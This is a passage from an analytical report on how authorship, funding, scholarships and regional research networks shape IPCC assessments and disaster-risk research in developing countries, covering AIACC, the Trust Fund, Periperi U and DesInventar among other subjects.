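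One sentence in the draft said that industry would need carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning the emissions left after other measures. Norway, an oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete those words. The deletion would have made the role of carbon capture sound less limited, and the authors did not accept it. Saint Lucia asked for a footnote on the technology's possible drawbacks.

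Bayer and Crippa stress that a comment that serves a national interest may still be right. A global report can easily overlook local conditions, and a government is often well placed to notice when it does. But a government can only correct such mistakes if it has people to read the draft, and many of the countries with the least research about them are also short of officials.

### Topics and framing

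Government comments mostly change words and sentences. There is less evidence on whether wider authorship adds new subjects to a report or changes how it describes familiar ones.

The clearest attempt to predict a report's content from its authors concerns Indigenous peoples. For *Authorship in IPCC AR5 and its implications for content*, Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford (2012) looked up what the 309 authors of Working Group II's AR5 report had published, while the report was still being written. Only nine had written about climate change and Indigenous populations, and they worked on six of the 30 chapters. Ford and colleagues therefore feared that the report would treat the subject poorly.

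Ford, Cameron and colleagues (2016) found in *Including indigenous knowledge and experience in IPCC assessment reports* that the finished report had more material on Indigenous peoples than AR4 did. But the coverage was general and brief, engaged little with Indigenous knowledge, and largely overlooked the history behind Indigenous peoples' present circumstances. These shortcomings fit the earlier warning fairly well, though coverage grew even with so few specialists.

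These two studies are about expertise rather than nationality. The IPCC could have improved the chapters by appointing specialists from Canada and Australia, without raising the share of authors from developing countries. And an economist from Lagos or São Paulo may know no more about Indigenous peoples than one from Berlin. To get a subject covered, the Bureau has to look for people who study it.

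Justice became more prominent in AR6. Working Group II's 2022 summary listed colonialism among the historical causes of vulnerability to climate change, which its AR5 summary had not done. The 2022 summary also divided climate justice into three parts: how people share benefits and burdens, who takes part in decisions, and whether institutions respect different cultures and perspectives.

Authors from former colonies may well have argued for the change, but growth in research on climate justice could also explain it. That research grew considerably in the eight years between the reports, so even a team with the same nationalities as AR5's would have had much more of it to assess. Researchers could better test the effect of authorship by comparing chapters from the same cycle that had similar literature but different mixtures of authors, or by following one disputed passage through successive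 drafts to see who proposed each change. They could already do part of this with the published drafts and review comments, but discussions within a chapter team are mostly private.

### The dispute over fairness in mitigation scenarios

Researchers in developing countries have objected most strongly to the mitigation scenarios that Working Group III uses. A mitigation scenario is a computer simulation of how economies, energy systems and land use could change while warming stays below a chosen limit. Programs called integrated assessment models produce these scenarios, and IIASA, the institute at the centre of AR5's author network, runs one of the best known.

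Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, analysed 556 scenarios from AR6 that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. In all of them, today's inequalities between regions in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. Developed countries still use more fossil fuel per person than developing countries, while developing countries remove more carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

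A year earlier, in a Third World Network briefing under that title, the same three researchers had advised developing countries not to accept the scenarios as a benchmark in climate negotiations (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023). Experts who support African negotiators have raised similar concerns, according to African Arguments' *Modelling injustice*. In *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) have since extended the critique to the risk of hunger and the division of the remaining carbon budget, and made proposals for AR7.

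The design of many of the models helps explain these results. They calculate the cheapest way for the whole world to stay within an emissions limit, often with the same carbon price everywhere. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $20 in India and $60 in Germany. A model that minimises total cost will place the cut in India first, even though Germany is richer and has emitted far more per person. Germany could pay for the cut, but the model does not cover whether it should. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments*, by researchers at IIASA and elsewhere, describes the AR6 investment pathways as "agnostic about who should finance these".

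The IPCC also warned, in a passage that Jayaraman and colleagues quote, that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity and that it is neutral about the assumptions they do make. This is accurate but only partly answers the objection, because negotiators use the regional numbers as a guide to what each country ought to do and can easily forget the caveat once a number has become a target.

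Some of the modellers now agree with much of the criticism. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues develop these models or work closely with them. (The first author is Shonali Pachauri of IIASA, not the former IPCC chair.) In *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (2026), they acknowledge that modelling groups are mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that cost-minimising models often place large, early emission cuts in regions with little money and weak institutions. They argue that modellers should build fair shares of effort and finance into scenarios from the start, instead of calculating them afterwards.

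But they also point out that income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent decades even in SSP2, the storyline most scenarios start from. SSP2 is a "middle of the road" future in which economic and social trends continue roughly as before. Kanitkar and colleagues can reasonably say that the scenarios leave too much inequality in 2050, but the same scenarios may be too optimistic as forecasts. Modellers who assumed much faster convergence would have to explain what would cause it.

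Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, tested 574 AR6 scenarios against five ideas of fairness. They asked whether total consumption rises, whether the worst-off regions gain most, whether the gaps between regions close, whether every region reaches a minimum, and whether all stay below a maximum. They applied these tests to energy for housing, energy for transport, and meat.

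Under the stricter of two sets of thresholds, 71 per cent of scenarios met at least one test for housing, and 94 per cent met at least one for transport. All 305 scenarios with figures for meat met at least one. Priority for the worst-off was the most common pattern, and a cap on consumption was the least common. Most of the scenarios that passed had not been designed with fairness in mind.

These results are consistent with those of Kanitkar and colleagues, because a scenario can give poorer regions the largest gains and still leave them much poorer than Europe in 2050. Meeting one test out of five is also easy, since a rise in the world's total consumption is enough, whoever does the consuming. More importantly, Scheifinger and colleagues found no sign that strict temperature limits rule out fairer outcomes. All five ideas of fairness appeared even among the scenarios with the least warming.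 They conclude that the storylines largely determine how scenarios distribute consumption, and modellers could choose different ones.

Several people worked on both of the 2026 papers, including Pachauri and Keywan Riahi, who directs IIASA's energy and climate programme, so the papers are largely a response from the institutions under criticism. Their authors know the models well, which makes their concessions more convincing, but they also have an interest in reforming the models rather than replacing them. Riahi describes scenarios as "visions of who gets what future" in IIASA's *Rebuilding trust in global climate mitigation scenarios*, which is close to what the critics have been saying.

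Governments and their advisers can also use the existing scenarios more carefully. Pachauri and colleagues give the example of the European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change, which recommended cutting net emissions to 90 to 95 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040. The board recommended a stricter target than the middle of the range of scenarios because it took into account Europe's high past emissions.

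The dispute shows that changing the authors can do little by itself. Almost half of Working Group III's AR6 authors came from developing countries and economies in transition, but the scenarios they had to assess came mostly from modelling teams in rich countries. They could explain the weaknesses of those scenarios but couldn't replace them, because modelling teams in places like Delhi or Nairobi had not produced hundreds of alternatives.

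For this to change, more groups in developing countries would need the staff, computers and years of funding that a global model requires. According to Pachauri and colleagues, modellers are already compiling an official, vetted database of national and sectoral scenarios. This is cheaper and could bring in work by teams without a global model.

### Research that does not exist

The lack of scenarios from poorer countries is part of a wider shortage of research. Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021) measured how uneven research on climate impacts is in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*. They trained a language model to recognise papers on observed effects of climate change and to identify the places and subjects studied. They then compared those places with maps showing where human influence had changed temperature or rainfall.

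They estimated that about 100,000 papers described such effects. Human-caused changes were probably already affecting places where 85 per cent of the world's people live. But strong evidence of effects that might be due to those changes was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Some of the gap may exist because the databases cover English-language journals best, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

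A shortage of studies can make an assessment misleading even if every author is careful. IPCC authors state how confident they are in a finding, and their confidence depends partly on the amount of evidence. If ten studies describe worsening floods in the Rhine valley and one describes them in southern Malawi, the authors can reasonably be more confident about the Rhine. A hasty reader may mistake the lower confidence about Malawi for a sign that flooding is less of a problem there.

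Funding explains part of the shortage. In *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa*, Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues (2022) used a database of research grants to trace three decades of spending from 1990. Research on Africa received 3.8 per cent of the world's climate research funding. Institutions in Europe and North America received 78 per cent of that money. African institutions received 14.5 per cent of it, or about half of one per cent of all climate research funding.

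Institutions outside Africa can do good research on African floods and harvests, often with African colleagues. But the institution that holds the grant usually has more say in which questions to study, and its staff are better placed to publish the results. Those publications count when the IPCC chooses its authors. Grants therefore help determine both what a chapter on Africa can cite and who writes it.

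An author with local knowledge can compensate to some extent. The hydrologist from Malawi might know of a ministry's flood survey that her co-authors would never have found. She might also persuade colleagues to publish results before the deadline, as the agriculture team did in AR5. But if nobody has measured floods in the settlements she studies, appointing her can't produce ten years of measurements in time for AR7. Paying now for a river gauge and a technician would do more to improve later reports' coverage of Malawi.

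## What training, travel money and fellowships achieved

The largest attempt to supply missing research began in 2001, the year of the IPCC's third report, AR3. Its authors had found very little research on how climate change would affect farming, water or health in developing countries. The IPCC, the UN Environment Programme and two international science organisations then asked the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, to fund studies of these effects. The resulting programme, AIACC (Assessments of Impacts and Adaptations to Climate Change), supported 24 studies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and small island states until 2006.

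### Research paid for before AR4

The GEF gave AIACC $7.5 million, and more than 350 scientists, students and others from 50 developing countries took part. They produced 108 peer-reviewed papers, 14 books and 75 student theses, according to an independent evaluation, *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP GEF Project* (Hay, Larson and Perez, 2007). AR4 cited AIACC's findings more than 100 times, and 27 members of AIACC's teams became coordinating lead authors or lead authors of the report. In AR4, the IPCC (2007) credited studies such as AIACC's with greatly improving coverage of developing regions, but called for more research in Latin America and Africa.

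The papers are the clearest of these results, because most of the studies behind them would probably not have taken place without the money. AIACC's effect on the number of developing-country authors is less clear. Counts in *Assessing the Effects of Participation in IPCC* (Singh and Patwardhan, 2015) add up to 158 lead and coordinating lead authors from developing countries in AR3 and 169 in AR4. The 27 from AIACC were therefore about a sixth of AR4's developing-country authors, but the total rose by only 11, and the developing countries' share fell from 34 to 32 per cent. Presumably, some of the 27 would have become authors anyway, or took places that would otherwise have gone to other scientists from the same regions. The total might also have fallen without AIACC.

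Nobody formally recorded what the teams could do at the start, so Hay and colleagues had to infer it from proposals, reports and interviews. They nevertheless judged the programme extremely effective. The GEF evaluation office's own review, *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4* (Spearman, 2009), lowered the rating for outcomes from "highly satisfactory" to "satisfactory", and for monitoring from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory".

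AIACC's training had mixed results. The organisers of a workshop at the University of East Anglia meant to teach every team to downscale climate models, which means turning coarse global results into local projections, but the participants lacked the technical background. A mentoring scheme also fell far short of its potential. It worked better when teams chose their own mentors. The evaluators recommended paying mentors properly and calling them "technical advisors", which sounded less condescending.

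Giving the teams control of their own studies worked better. The original plan relied on standard IPCC methods and on scenarios that covered only climate change, but many teams found these unsuited to local conditions. A team in the lower Mekong basin, for example, could not separate farmers' responses to the climate from their responses to economic and social change. The managers came to treat each team as independent but accountable. Many team leaders continued the work after their funding ended.

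National governments made less use of the findings than the IPCC did. AIACC concentrated at first on producing results for the IPCC, and many teams had little contact with officials when they wrote their proposals. The studies that influenced policy most involved officials very early and kept them involved.

### The Trust Fund

Most of the IPCC Trust Fund pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings. For a session of the Panel, it covers 120 journeys, one for a delegate from each eligible country, at a standard cost of 4,000 Swiss francs each. Funding a second delegate would help governments that cannot follow several meetings at once. According to the IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025), this would cost an extra 2.9 million francs between 2026 and 2029 for approval sessions alone, or 4.3 million for every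 session.

The fund also pays for authors to travel to meetings. The IPCC (2025) budgeted for 90 journeys to the first AR7 meeting of Working Group I, which has 88 authors from developing countries and economies in transition. Each journey costs about 4,700 francs, including the standard allowance for meeting costs, so sending one author to all four meetings costs nearly 19,000 francs.

It is hard to say how much travel funding changes a report. Nearly every eligible author can get it, so there is no similar group without it, and denying it to some authors for an experiment would be indefensible. The best evidence comes from occasions when the money ran short. The session that approved AR6's Synthesis Report in March 2023 finished two and a half days late. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former IPCC vice-chair, complained that many developing countries missed the end because they had no funding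 to stay, as Hughes (2024) recounts in *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*. A reserve for extra hotel nights would have been a cheap way to keep their delegates there for the final decisions.

The fund spent 6.9 million francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, according to the IPCC (2026). Its value has fallen by roughly 30 per cent in recent years, which Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes to the loss of American money and uneven support from other countries. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that by the middle of 2026 the secretariat had received only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget.

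The milder of the secretariat's two plans for cuts would protect government delegates better than authors. From 2027, the Panel would still hold its sessions in person, but Working Group authors would meet in person only for their fourth and last meeting. Working Group I would lose little in AR7, because the IPCC budgeted for its first three meetings in 2025 and 2026. Any group that still had an earlier meeting to hold would have to hold it online, which is hardest on authors with poor connections.

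### Scholarships from the Nobel Peace Prize

The IPCC put its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money into a scholarship fund for young researchers from developing countries, especially the least developed ones. The fund has since made more than 110 awards in seven rounds, mostly to PhD students. When the IPCC announced the third round, it said it expected the recipients to contribute to later assessments by adding research and expertise in regions that had too little of both.

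Very little of the prize money has reached students. Of the first 90 recipients, 55 had support from the Prince Albert II of Monaco Foundation, 25 from the Cuomo Foundation, also in Monaco, and six from the insurer AXA's research fund. Gustafsson (2022) found in *Early Career Researchers* that the IPCC's own fund paid for only four. One reason was that the scheme's board of trustees was inactive for almost three years after 2016, and another was that the IPCC's small secretariat had little time to run the scheme. The fund held about 950,000 francs in July 2016 and 1.72 million at the start of 2025, enough for more than 50 awards of the usual size.

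When the IPCC (2016) reviewed the first two rounds of awards, 13 of the 24 students had not yet graduated. But according to the dates listed in the review, seven of the nine students in the first round had finished, and five of the 13 expected to finish before the end of the year. The main fault was in the design of the awards. They lasted two years, but a doctorate usually takes longer, so most students ran out of IPCC money before they finished. Some awards were also too small to secure a place on a PhD programme.

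The secretariat also found it hard to keep track of students afterwards. Its review gives the dates of their degrees but not how many went on to work on an assessment, as the IPCC had hoped they would. The review also acknowledges that many larger climate scholarships had appeared in the previous ten years. The main funders' limit in 2010 was €30,000 over two years. The IPCC offered the same sum in its call for 2025, although prices had risen.

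That call gave priority to students from the least developed countries and small islands who were studying outside their country of origin, so a Malawian doctoral student at Leeds would come ahead of one at a university in Malawi. Foreign study may well offer better supervision and equipment, but it does less for Malawi's universities and may add to the concentration of training that worried Corbera and colleagues.

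### Chapter scientists and IPBES fellows

Chapter scientists learn how an assessment works by helping to write one. They check references, prepare figures, take notes and record how authors have answered reviewers. The IPCC introduced the role officially in AR5, after criticism of errors in AR4. In the special report on 1.5°C of warming, all the chapter scientists contributed enough to the content to earn recognition as contributing authors.

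The way the IPCC recruited chapter scientists affected who could benefit. In Working Groups I and II, coordinating lead authors hired their own assistants, often young researchers they already knew at institutions in developed countries. Working Group III recruited more fairly, through an open call for people from developing countries, but its chapter scientists were volunteers who might give up to 30 per cent of their working time. Until 2019 the group also depended on outside donations for their travel. The IPCC then agreed that the scholarship fund could help pay for it, provided this did not harm the scholarships.

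*Early-career scientists in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, by Gustafsson and Berg (2020), is one of the few studies of the chapter scientist role. Gustafsson later warned that chapter scientists risk exploitation, because their tasks depend on a senior colleague whom they may find it hard to refuse. The IPCC has neither standardised the job nor monitored what people gain from it. Building research capacity is not part of its formal mandate, so this training is largely a by-product of finishing the report.

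IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, does have that mandate. Its fellows are early-career researchers who work on a chapter in a role equivalent to a lead author's, with an experienced mentor and an annual training workshop. Gustafsson, who evaluated the fellowship with colleagues in 2020, presents it as a model for the IPCC and argues from several studies that junior researchers can match senior ones if they have suitable guidance. This is good evidence that fellows can do the work, but it doesn't establish whether the fellowship gives a lasting advantage to people who would not otherwise have become authors.

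The Mountain Research Initiative's *The IPBES Fellowship Programme* (2025) states that applicants need a nomination from a government or an organisation. The fellowship shares this weakness with IPCC authorship, because some governments nominate nobody. IPBES also accepts fellows from all backgrounds, so Europeans can benefit too. Fellows are generally no older than 35, and the IPCC's review of its scholarships had warned that age limits could disadvantage some regions and one sex. People who had to earn money or raise children before starting a doctorate may be too old by the time they qualify.

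### Whether IPCC service raises a researcher's output

Singh and Patwardhan tried to measure what scientists gain from serving as authors. They counted the journal papers published by AR2, AR3 and AR4 authors from the least developed countries over 11 years, from five years before each report to five years after it. They then fitted a straight line to the yearly totals. The table gives the slope of that line, which is the average yearly change in the number of papers by the whole group.

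| Report | Lead and coordinating lead authors | Contributing authors |
|---|---|---|
| AR2 (1995) | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| AR3 (2001) | +0.50 | −0.07 |
| AR4 (2007) | +0.85 | +0.06 |

For AR2 and AR3, a t-test found that the averages for the years before and after differed by more than chance would usually produce. Papers with several authors also became more common. Singh and Patwardhan suggest that people meet future co-authors through IPCC service.

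The gains were modest. AR4 had 20 lead and coordinating lead authors from the least developed countries. Their combined output rose with a slope of 0.85 papers a year per year, so by the end of the period they were together publishing eight or nine more papers a year than at the beginning, or less than half an extra paper per author.

It is also doubtful that the IPCC caused these gains. Many researchers publish more as their careers advance, and the Bureau tends to choose people who are already doing well. The contributing authors are only a loose comparison, because they may have been less established to begin with. Authors also do most of their work in the years before a report appears, so the "before" period includes much of their service. A straight line through all 11 years cannot show whether output began rising when they joined or was already rising.

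### Why the success of alumni is weak evidence

Any scheme that selects promising people will have successful alumni, even if it does nothing for them. Suppose a fellowship takes 20 of 200 applicants, and six of them become IPCC authors. If five of the 20 applicants ranked just below them also become authors without the fellowship, it might account for only one of the six.

A second bias is that successful fellows are easier to trace. A former fellow who becomes a lead author appears on a public list, whereas one who has left research may not answer an email. If a programme traces only half its alumni, that half will probably have done better than the rest.

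A fairer test would compare the change among people who were chosen with the change among similar people who were not:

effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the chosen group's average yearly output before and after selection, and N₁ and N₂ are the same averages for those not chosen. If IPCC authors went from two papers a year to four, while comparable nominees went from two to three and a half, the estimated effect of IPCC service would be half a paper a year. This assumes that output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without IPCC service, which is most plausible when the comparison is with nominees who only just missed selection.

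The IPCC already holds much of what such a study needs. Working Group II turned down 147 African nominees for AR7, and some were presumably almost as strong as the 44 it chose. For the scholarships, the IPCC's chair and vice-chairs draw up a shortlist and the funders choose from it, so shortlisted candidates who miss out would make a good comparison group. Both studies would cost little because publications and author lists are public, though the researchers would need the IPCC's permission to use the names.

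### Solar geoengineering and the influence of funders

The Degrees Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, pays researchers in low- and middle-income countries to study solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. It is highly contested because one country could deploy it and alter rainfall in others, and opponents fear that even research will make deployment more likely or weaken efforts to cut emissions.

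According to the Degrees Initiative's *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025), 14 of its grantees have roles in AR7, one as a coordinating lead author, eight as lead authors and five as review editors. Four of them work on the same Working Group I chapter, about how the Earth would respond as temperatures stabilise. Including earlier reports, 27 grantees have been IPCC authors or editors.

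These figures do not show that the grants led to the appointments. Most of the 14 already had careers in subjects such as hydrology or atmospheric chemistry and added geoengineering to their work. Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science is serving for the third time, and two others are vice-chairs of Working Group I. The Degrees Initiative seems to be good at finding people the IPCC also values, which is useful but different from training them.

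Andy Parker, who founded the organisation, says the aim is for Southern researchers to "ask their own questions", but they can do so only within the subject the funder has chosen. A hydrologist who accepts a grant to model rainfall under geoengineering has less time to study the floods her own city faces now. In a small, controversial field, a single funder may also support much of the expertise in the Global South, in which case most of the experts who come forward to assess the technology may have grants to study it.

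But without such grants, nearly all the research would come from rich countries, and governments in Africa or South Asia would have to rely on it when deciding whether to oppose deployment. A grant to study a technology also does not make someone an advocate for it. The field would be less likely to become one-sided if several funders with different views paid for the work, including some that supported research on the case against deployment.

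Funders shape less controversial programmes too. The trust deed for the IPCC's scholarships gives the choice of scholars to a board of the IPCC's chair and vice-chairs, but the IPCC's *Scholarship Programme* describes the funding partners making the final selection. The topics suggested for 2025 included regenerative viticulture (growing grapes in ways that restore the soil), which is probably not a high priority for many of the least developed countries. AIACC had a milder version of the problem, since it began from gaps that mattered to the IPCC, and national officials were slower to take an interest.

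### Paying for research or for attendance

AIACC spent about two-thirds of its GEF money on the studies and on organisations that provided training, or roughly $200,000 for each of the 24 teams. At today's rates, $200,000 would send about ten authors to every meeting of an IPCC cycle, ignoring two decades of inflation.

Those ten authors could take part at once, but only with research that already existed. A study produces data and papers that any later author can use, and the publications may help local researchers get appointed. Paying only for attendance therefore works better where good research exists but the researchers cannot afford to travel, as may be the case in much of Brazil or India. In countries with very little research, such as Malawi, money for studies should come first.

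The two kinds of support also depend on each other. AR4 might have made less use of AIACC's results if none of the researchers who produced them had been on its author teams, and those researchers needed travel money to take part. Spearman also passed on a warning that AIACC's institutions would turn to other subjects if funding for climate research ran out.

Research also has to be funded years before the assessment it is meant to inform. AIACC was planned for four years but took five, and it finished the year before AR4 appeared. A similar programme starting in 2027 would end after AR7 on any timetable governments are considering, so its sponsors would have to plan it for AR8.

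## Regional networks and global bodies in disaster-risk research

AIACC was a temporary project that began from gaps that mattered to the IPCC. From the early 1990s, disaster researchers in Latin America, South Asia and Africa set up networks that were meant to be more permanent. They ran these networks themselves and chose their own research questions. The three best known are LA RED, Duryog Nivaran and Periperi U, which developed as sister organisations but had very different funding.

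### LA RED and the social study of disasters

In the 1970s, earthquakes struck Peru, Nicaragua and Guatemala, and a hurricane devastated Honduras. Nearly all the social scientists who came to study how people recovered were foreigners who published in English. Anthony Oliver-Smith, an American anthropologist, spent ten years following the survivors of Yungay, a Peruvian town buried by an avalanche. His book about them came out in English in 1986, and few people in the region read it.

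In Latin America, most of the money for disaster research went to seismologists, geologists and engineers. Each large disaster tended to produce a new institute, such as the national prevention centre that Mexico founded after the 1985 earthquake. These institutes learned a great deal about hazards but gave much less attention to why some families lived in weak houses on unstable slopes.

In 1992, 16 people who wanted to study that question founded the Network for Social Studies on Disaster Prevention in Latin America, or LA RED, in Puerto Limón, Costa Rica. FLACSO, a Latin American social science institute, organised the meeting, and the Peruvian office of ITDG, a British development charity, sponsored it. The International Development Research Centre, through which Canada funds research in poorer countries, soon asked the region's researchers for advice. Allan Lavell, a geographer at FLACSO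 who became one of the network's leading figures, responded with *Disaster Prevention and Mitigation in Latin America* (Lavell, 1993), which suggested what to study and which institutions could do the work.

About 22 years after its founding, LA RED listed 20 books, nine issues of a magazine and a core group of 31 researchers. It had also run comparative studies in several countries, trained local officials and helped to draft laws. Its members developed a vocabulary that many planners now use. They distinguished between corrective risk management (strengthening an existing school in an earthquake zone), prospective risk management (refusing permission to build a new one on a flood plain) and compensatory risk management (insuring against the remaining risk). They also wrote about "socio-natural" hazards, which people help to create, such as landslides on slopes that a city has cleared of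 trees.

Sierra, in *Penser les catastrophes "naturelles"*, describes LA RED as an epistemic community, a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and carry it into policy. Much of the rest of what is known about its history comes from its own members, who have an interest in making it look original. The first idea on the network's own list, that disasters are not natural, dates from a 1993 book, but researchers at the University of Bradford in England had made the same argument in the 1970s, mainly about droughts in Africa. LA RED also published Northern work in Spanish, including a 1996 translation of *At Risk*, the standard English-language book on vulnerability. Its most distinctive contribution was to gather evidence on disasters that others did not count because they were too small.

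### DesInventar and the losses nobody counted

In 1994 Lavell argued that small and medium-sized disasters deserved far more attention. LA RED was already collecting data on them through a project that started at the end of 1993 and covered events between 1990 and 1994, according to UNDRR, the UN disaster-risk office. UNDRR lists eight pilot countries, from Mexico to Argentina, in one account and gives the number as nine in another.

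The team first agreed on definitions, so that researchers in Lima and Guatemala City would record a flood in the same way. They then went through newspapers, official data, academic records and institutional reports, and noted each event, where it happened and what it destroyed. They wrote a program called DesInventar, from the Spanish for "disaster inventory", to store and search the results.

The main international database, EM-DAT, is run by a research centre in Belgium. It includes only events that meet at least one of four criteria (UNDRR and CRED, 2020): ten or more deaths, 100 or more people affected, a declared state of emergency, or a call for international help. GFDRR's *Disaster records*, a guide from a disaster-risk fund at the World Bank, notes that DesInventar, by contrast, has effectively no entry threshold.

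EM-DAT and DesInventar can give very different totals for the same year. Suppose 40 floods hit a country's informal settlements in one year, each killing two people and affecting 60. If no government declares an emergency or appeals for help, EM-DAT records none of them, while DesInventar records 80 deaths and 2,400 people affected. A minister who sees only EM-DAT could reasonably conclude that floods did little harm that year.

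According to the UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR), it and the UN Development Programme then paid for similar inventories in the Caribbean, Asia and Africa. The method began in Latin American newspaper archives and had reached Mozambique, next to Malawi, by September 2019. That month, staff from the Technical University of Mozambique joined a seminar on filling in records for a later version, DesInventar Sendai. Such an inventory may be the only long record available to a hydrologist who studies floods in informal settlements and has no river gauge.

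Small and medium, localised and frequent disasters caused 68 per cent of all economic losses from disasters across 104 countries between 2005 and 2017, according to PreventionWeb, an information service of the UN office. Poor households tend to absorb these losses themselves. The finding gives governments a reason to spend money on drains, retaining walls and building permits, which do little against a great earthquake but matter a good deal if most of the damage comes from ordinary rainy seasons.

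The figure measures economic losses, not deaths, and a single large earthquake can kill more people than thousands of local floods. It also covers only 13 years, a short time in which to observe rare catastrophes. An inventory that relies on newspapers will record more disasters where there are more journalists, so a rise in recorded losses may partly reflect better reporting. Researchers need both EM-DAT and DesInventar, because EM-DAT's thresholds make its records more comparable between countries but exclude most of the disasters DesInventar was built to record.

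### Duryog Nivaran in South Asia

Duryog Nivaran says it was founded in 1995 to bridge a gap in cross-border dialogue in the world's most disaster-prone region. Floods and cyclones in South Asia affect several countries at once, but their governments are often on poor terms, so a network of organisations could discuss subjects that officials might avoid.

Much like LA RED, it sees affected people as partners in their own recovery as well as victims, and holds that reducing disasters means reducing the vulnerability behind them. Duryog Nivaran (2025) describes a network for research, training and advocacy, so universities are only part of its audience. It also encourages responsible media reporting and collects examples of how communities have coped with floods, droughts and earthquakes. Its secretariat is in Colombo. *Annual Report 2025/2026* (Senanayake, Herath and colleagues, 2026) shows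 the network still at work after three decades, with material from groups such as the Dalit Women Rights Forum.

Surviving that long is an achievement in a field where many projects last three years, but it is weak evidence of influence, because annual reports list what an organisation did and seldom assess whether anything changed as a result. Duryog Nivaran's results are also harder to trace than LA RED's software, which carries a name and a date, because a conversation between a Nepali charity and a Bangladeshi official usually leaves no record. An outside evaluation that asked officials where their ideas came from would help, particularly if it included officials whom the network did not suggest.

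### Periperi U and its single funder

Periperi U has the most complete records of the three. It grew out of Periperi, an earlier southern African network that included charities. In 2005 universities in Algeria, Ethiopia, South Africa and Tanzania agreed to work together, and Ailsa Holloway, who ran a disaster-risk centre in South Africa, became its coordinator. At the time, foreign agencies that trained Africans in disaster management mostly bypassed African universities.

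The disaster office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided all the grant money. It gave $198,000 for a two-year pilot, then $3 million, then $4.9 million for 2011 to 2015. Reportedly, this was the first multi-million-dollar USAID grant in Africa without an American organisation as intermediary. The universities contributed staff time, buildings and administration. By 2015 the network had 11 universities, each with its own speciality, from earthquake engineering in Algiers to public health in Kampala.

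*Periperi U Phase III Summative Evaluation* (Ofir and Mentz, 2015) is an external review that the network's secretariat commissioned, as the grant required. It draws on interviews and surveys of 228 people and is very favourable overall. In under four years the partners had taught 593 degree students, about half of them postgraduates, and run 58 short courses for 1,447 people. Most of the academic programmes looked secure, although at least six universities still depended on outside grants for some of their staff.

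Research was the weaker side. Publications rose from 30 in the previous phase to 88, but part of the increase came from Moi University in Kenya, which had just joined, and Makerere in Uganda. Both already had strong records in public health, and some of their papers had little to do with disaster risk. Few other researchers cited the network's work, and the evaluators found only a handful of cases where its findings had informed policy. Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia, one of the best performers in teaching, had not yet produced any research.

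This is partly because the grant did not pay for postgraduate students or postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the research at most universities. Lecturers with heavy timetables had to find time for the research themselves. AIACC, which spent most of its money on studies, produced more papers but left no degree programmes behind. Africans ran the network, but it still had one of the IPCC's language problems, because partners who worked in French or Portuguese were at a disadvantage.

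In *Beyond Fragility*, Holloway and Fortune traced people who had taken the new degrees. Their analysis of jobs covers 201 graduates from Ethiopia and Madagascar. Ninety-eight worked for government, 59 for international organisations or charities, 22 for companies and 18 in education. Only four were unemployed, an employment rate of 98 per cent. The calculation leaves out 25 graduates of the same two programmes whom nobody could find. If all 25 were out of work, the rate would still be 87 per cent.

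These are the network's own figures, and USAID paid for the research. Holloway and Fortune say they did not examine whether the graduates reduced disaster losses. Holloway told Rippenaar-Moses (2017), in *USAID awards $4.1 million to African universities for disaster risk management*, that local expertise had markedly reduced dependence on international relief agencies. The job figures don't show whether this is true. In Ethiopia, 45 of the 99 graduates were working for international organisations and charities, so some of the new expertise was still within the agencies it was meant to replace.

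The evaluation had named dependence on a sole funder as a serious threat. USAID made one more award, of $4.1 million, to train more than 8,000 students and practitioners by 2019. About 3,400 of them were to be practitioners taking 130 short courses. Spread evenly over three years, that would have meant roughly 11 courses and 280 people a quarter. Periperi U (2019) reported that the partners ran five courses for 78 people between July and September 2019, although many universities were on their mid-year break. The partners then had 1,231 students enrolled across 12 universities and were discussing how to close the USAID grant by the end of November.

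Some of the universities were already short of money. Moi University cancelled a course for local chiefs, and the University of Buea in Cameroon considered delaying its second class of master's students. The Technical University of Mozambique was short of students instead. It had expected 70 new students but got one, because its new courses in oil and gas engineering were more popular.

The Periperi U network continued after its USAID grant ended. Stellenbosch University's *Disaster risk resilience network Periperi U steps up to help Africa* (2020) still described USAID as the network's supporter in May 2020, but later activities had other partners. Gabier's *PERIPERIi U teaches and talks about disaster risk reduction* (2021) reports an online course with the World Bank for 45 people from southern Africa. Another course followed later that year for the Sahel, and Stellenbosch University's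 *Periperi U/UNDP course boosts disaster risk capacity in Sahel* (2021) says the UN Development Programme helped to design it. A main subject of both courses was disaster financing, which is of great interest to development banks. Ofir and Mentz had counted the unusual flexibility of USAID's funding among the reasons for the network's success. Without that funding, the partners probably had to fit their plans more closely to what each new sponsor wanted.

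The degree programmes were the most likely to survive, since universities had taken on much of their cost. Joint work was the most at risk, because a university has good reason to pay its own lecturers but less reason to pay for a secretariat in another country or for meetings between 12 partners.

### Who cites and leads disaster research

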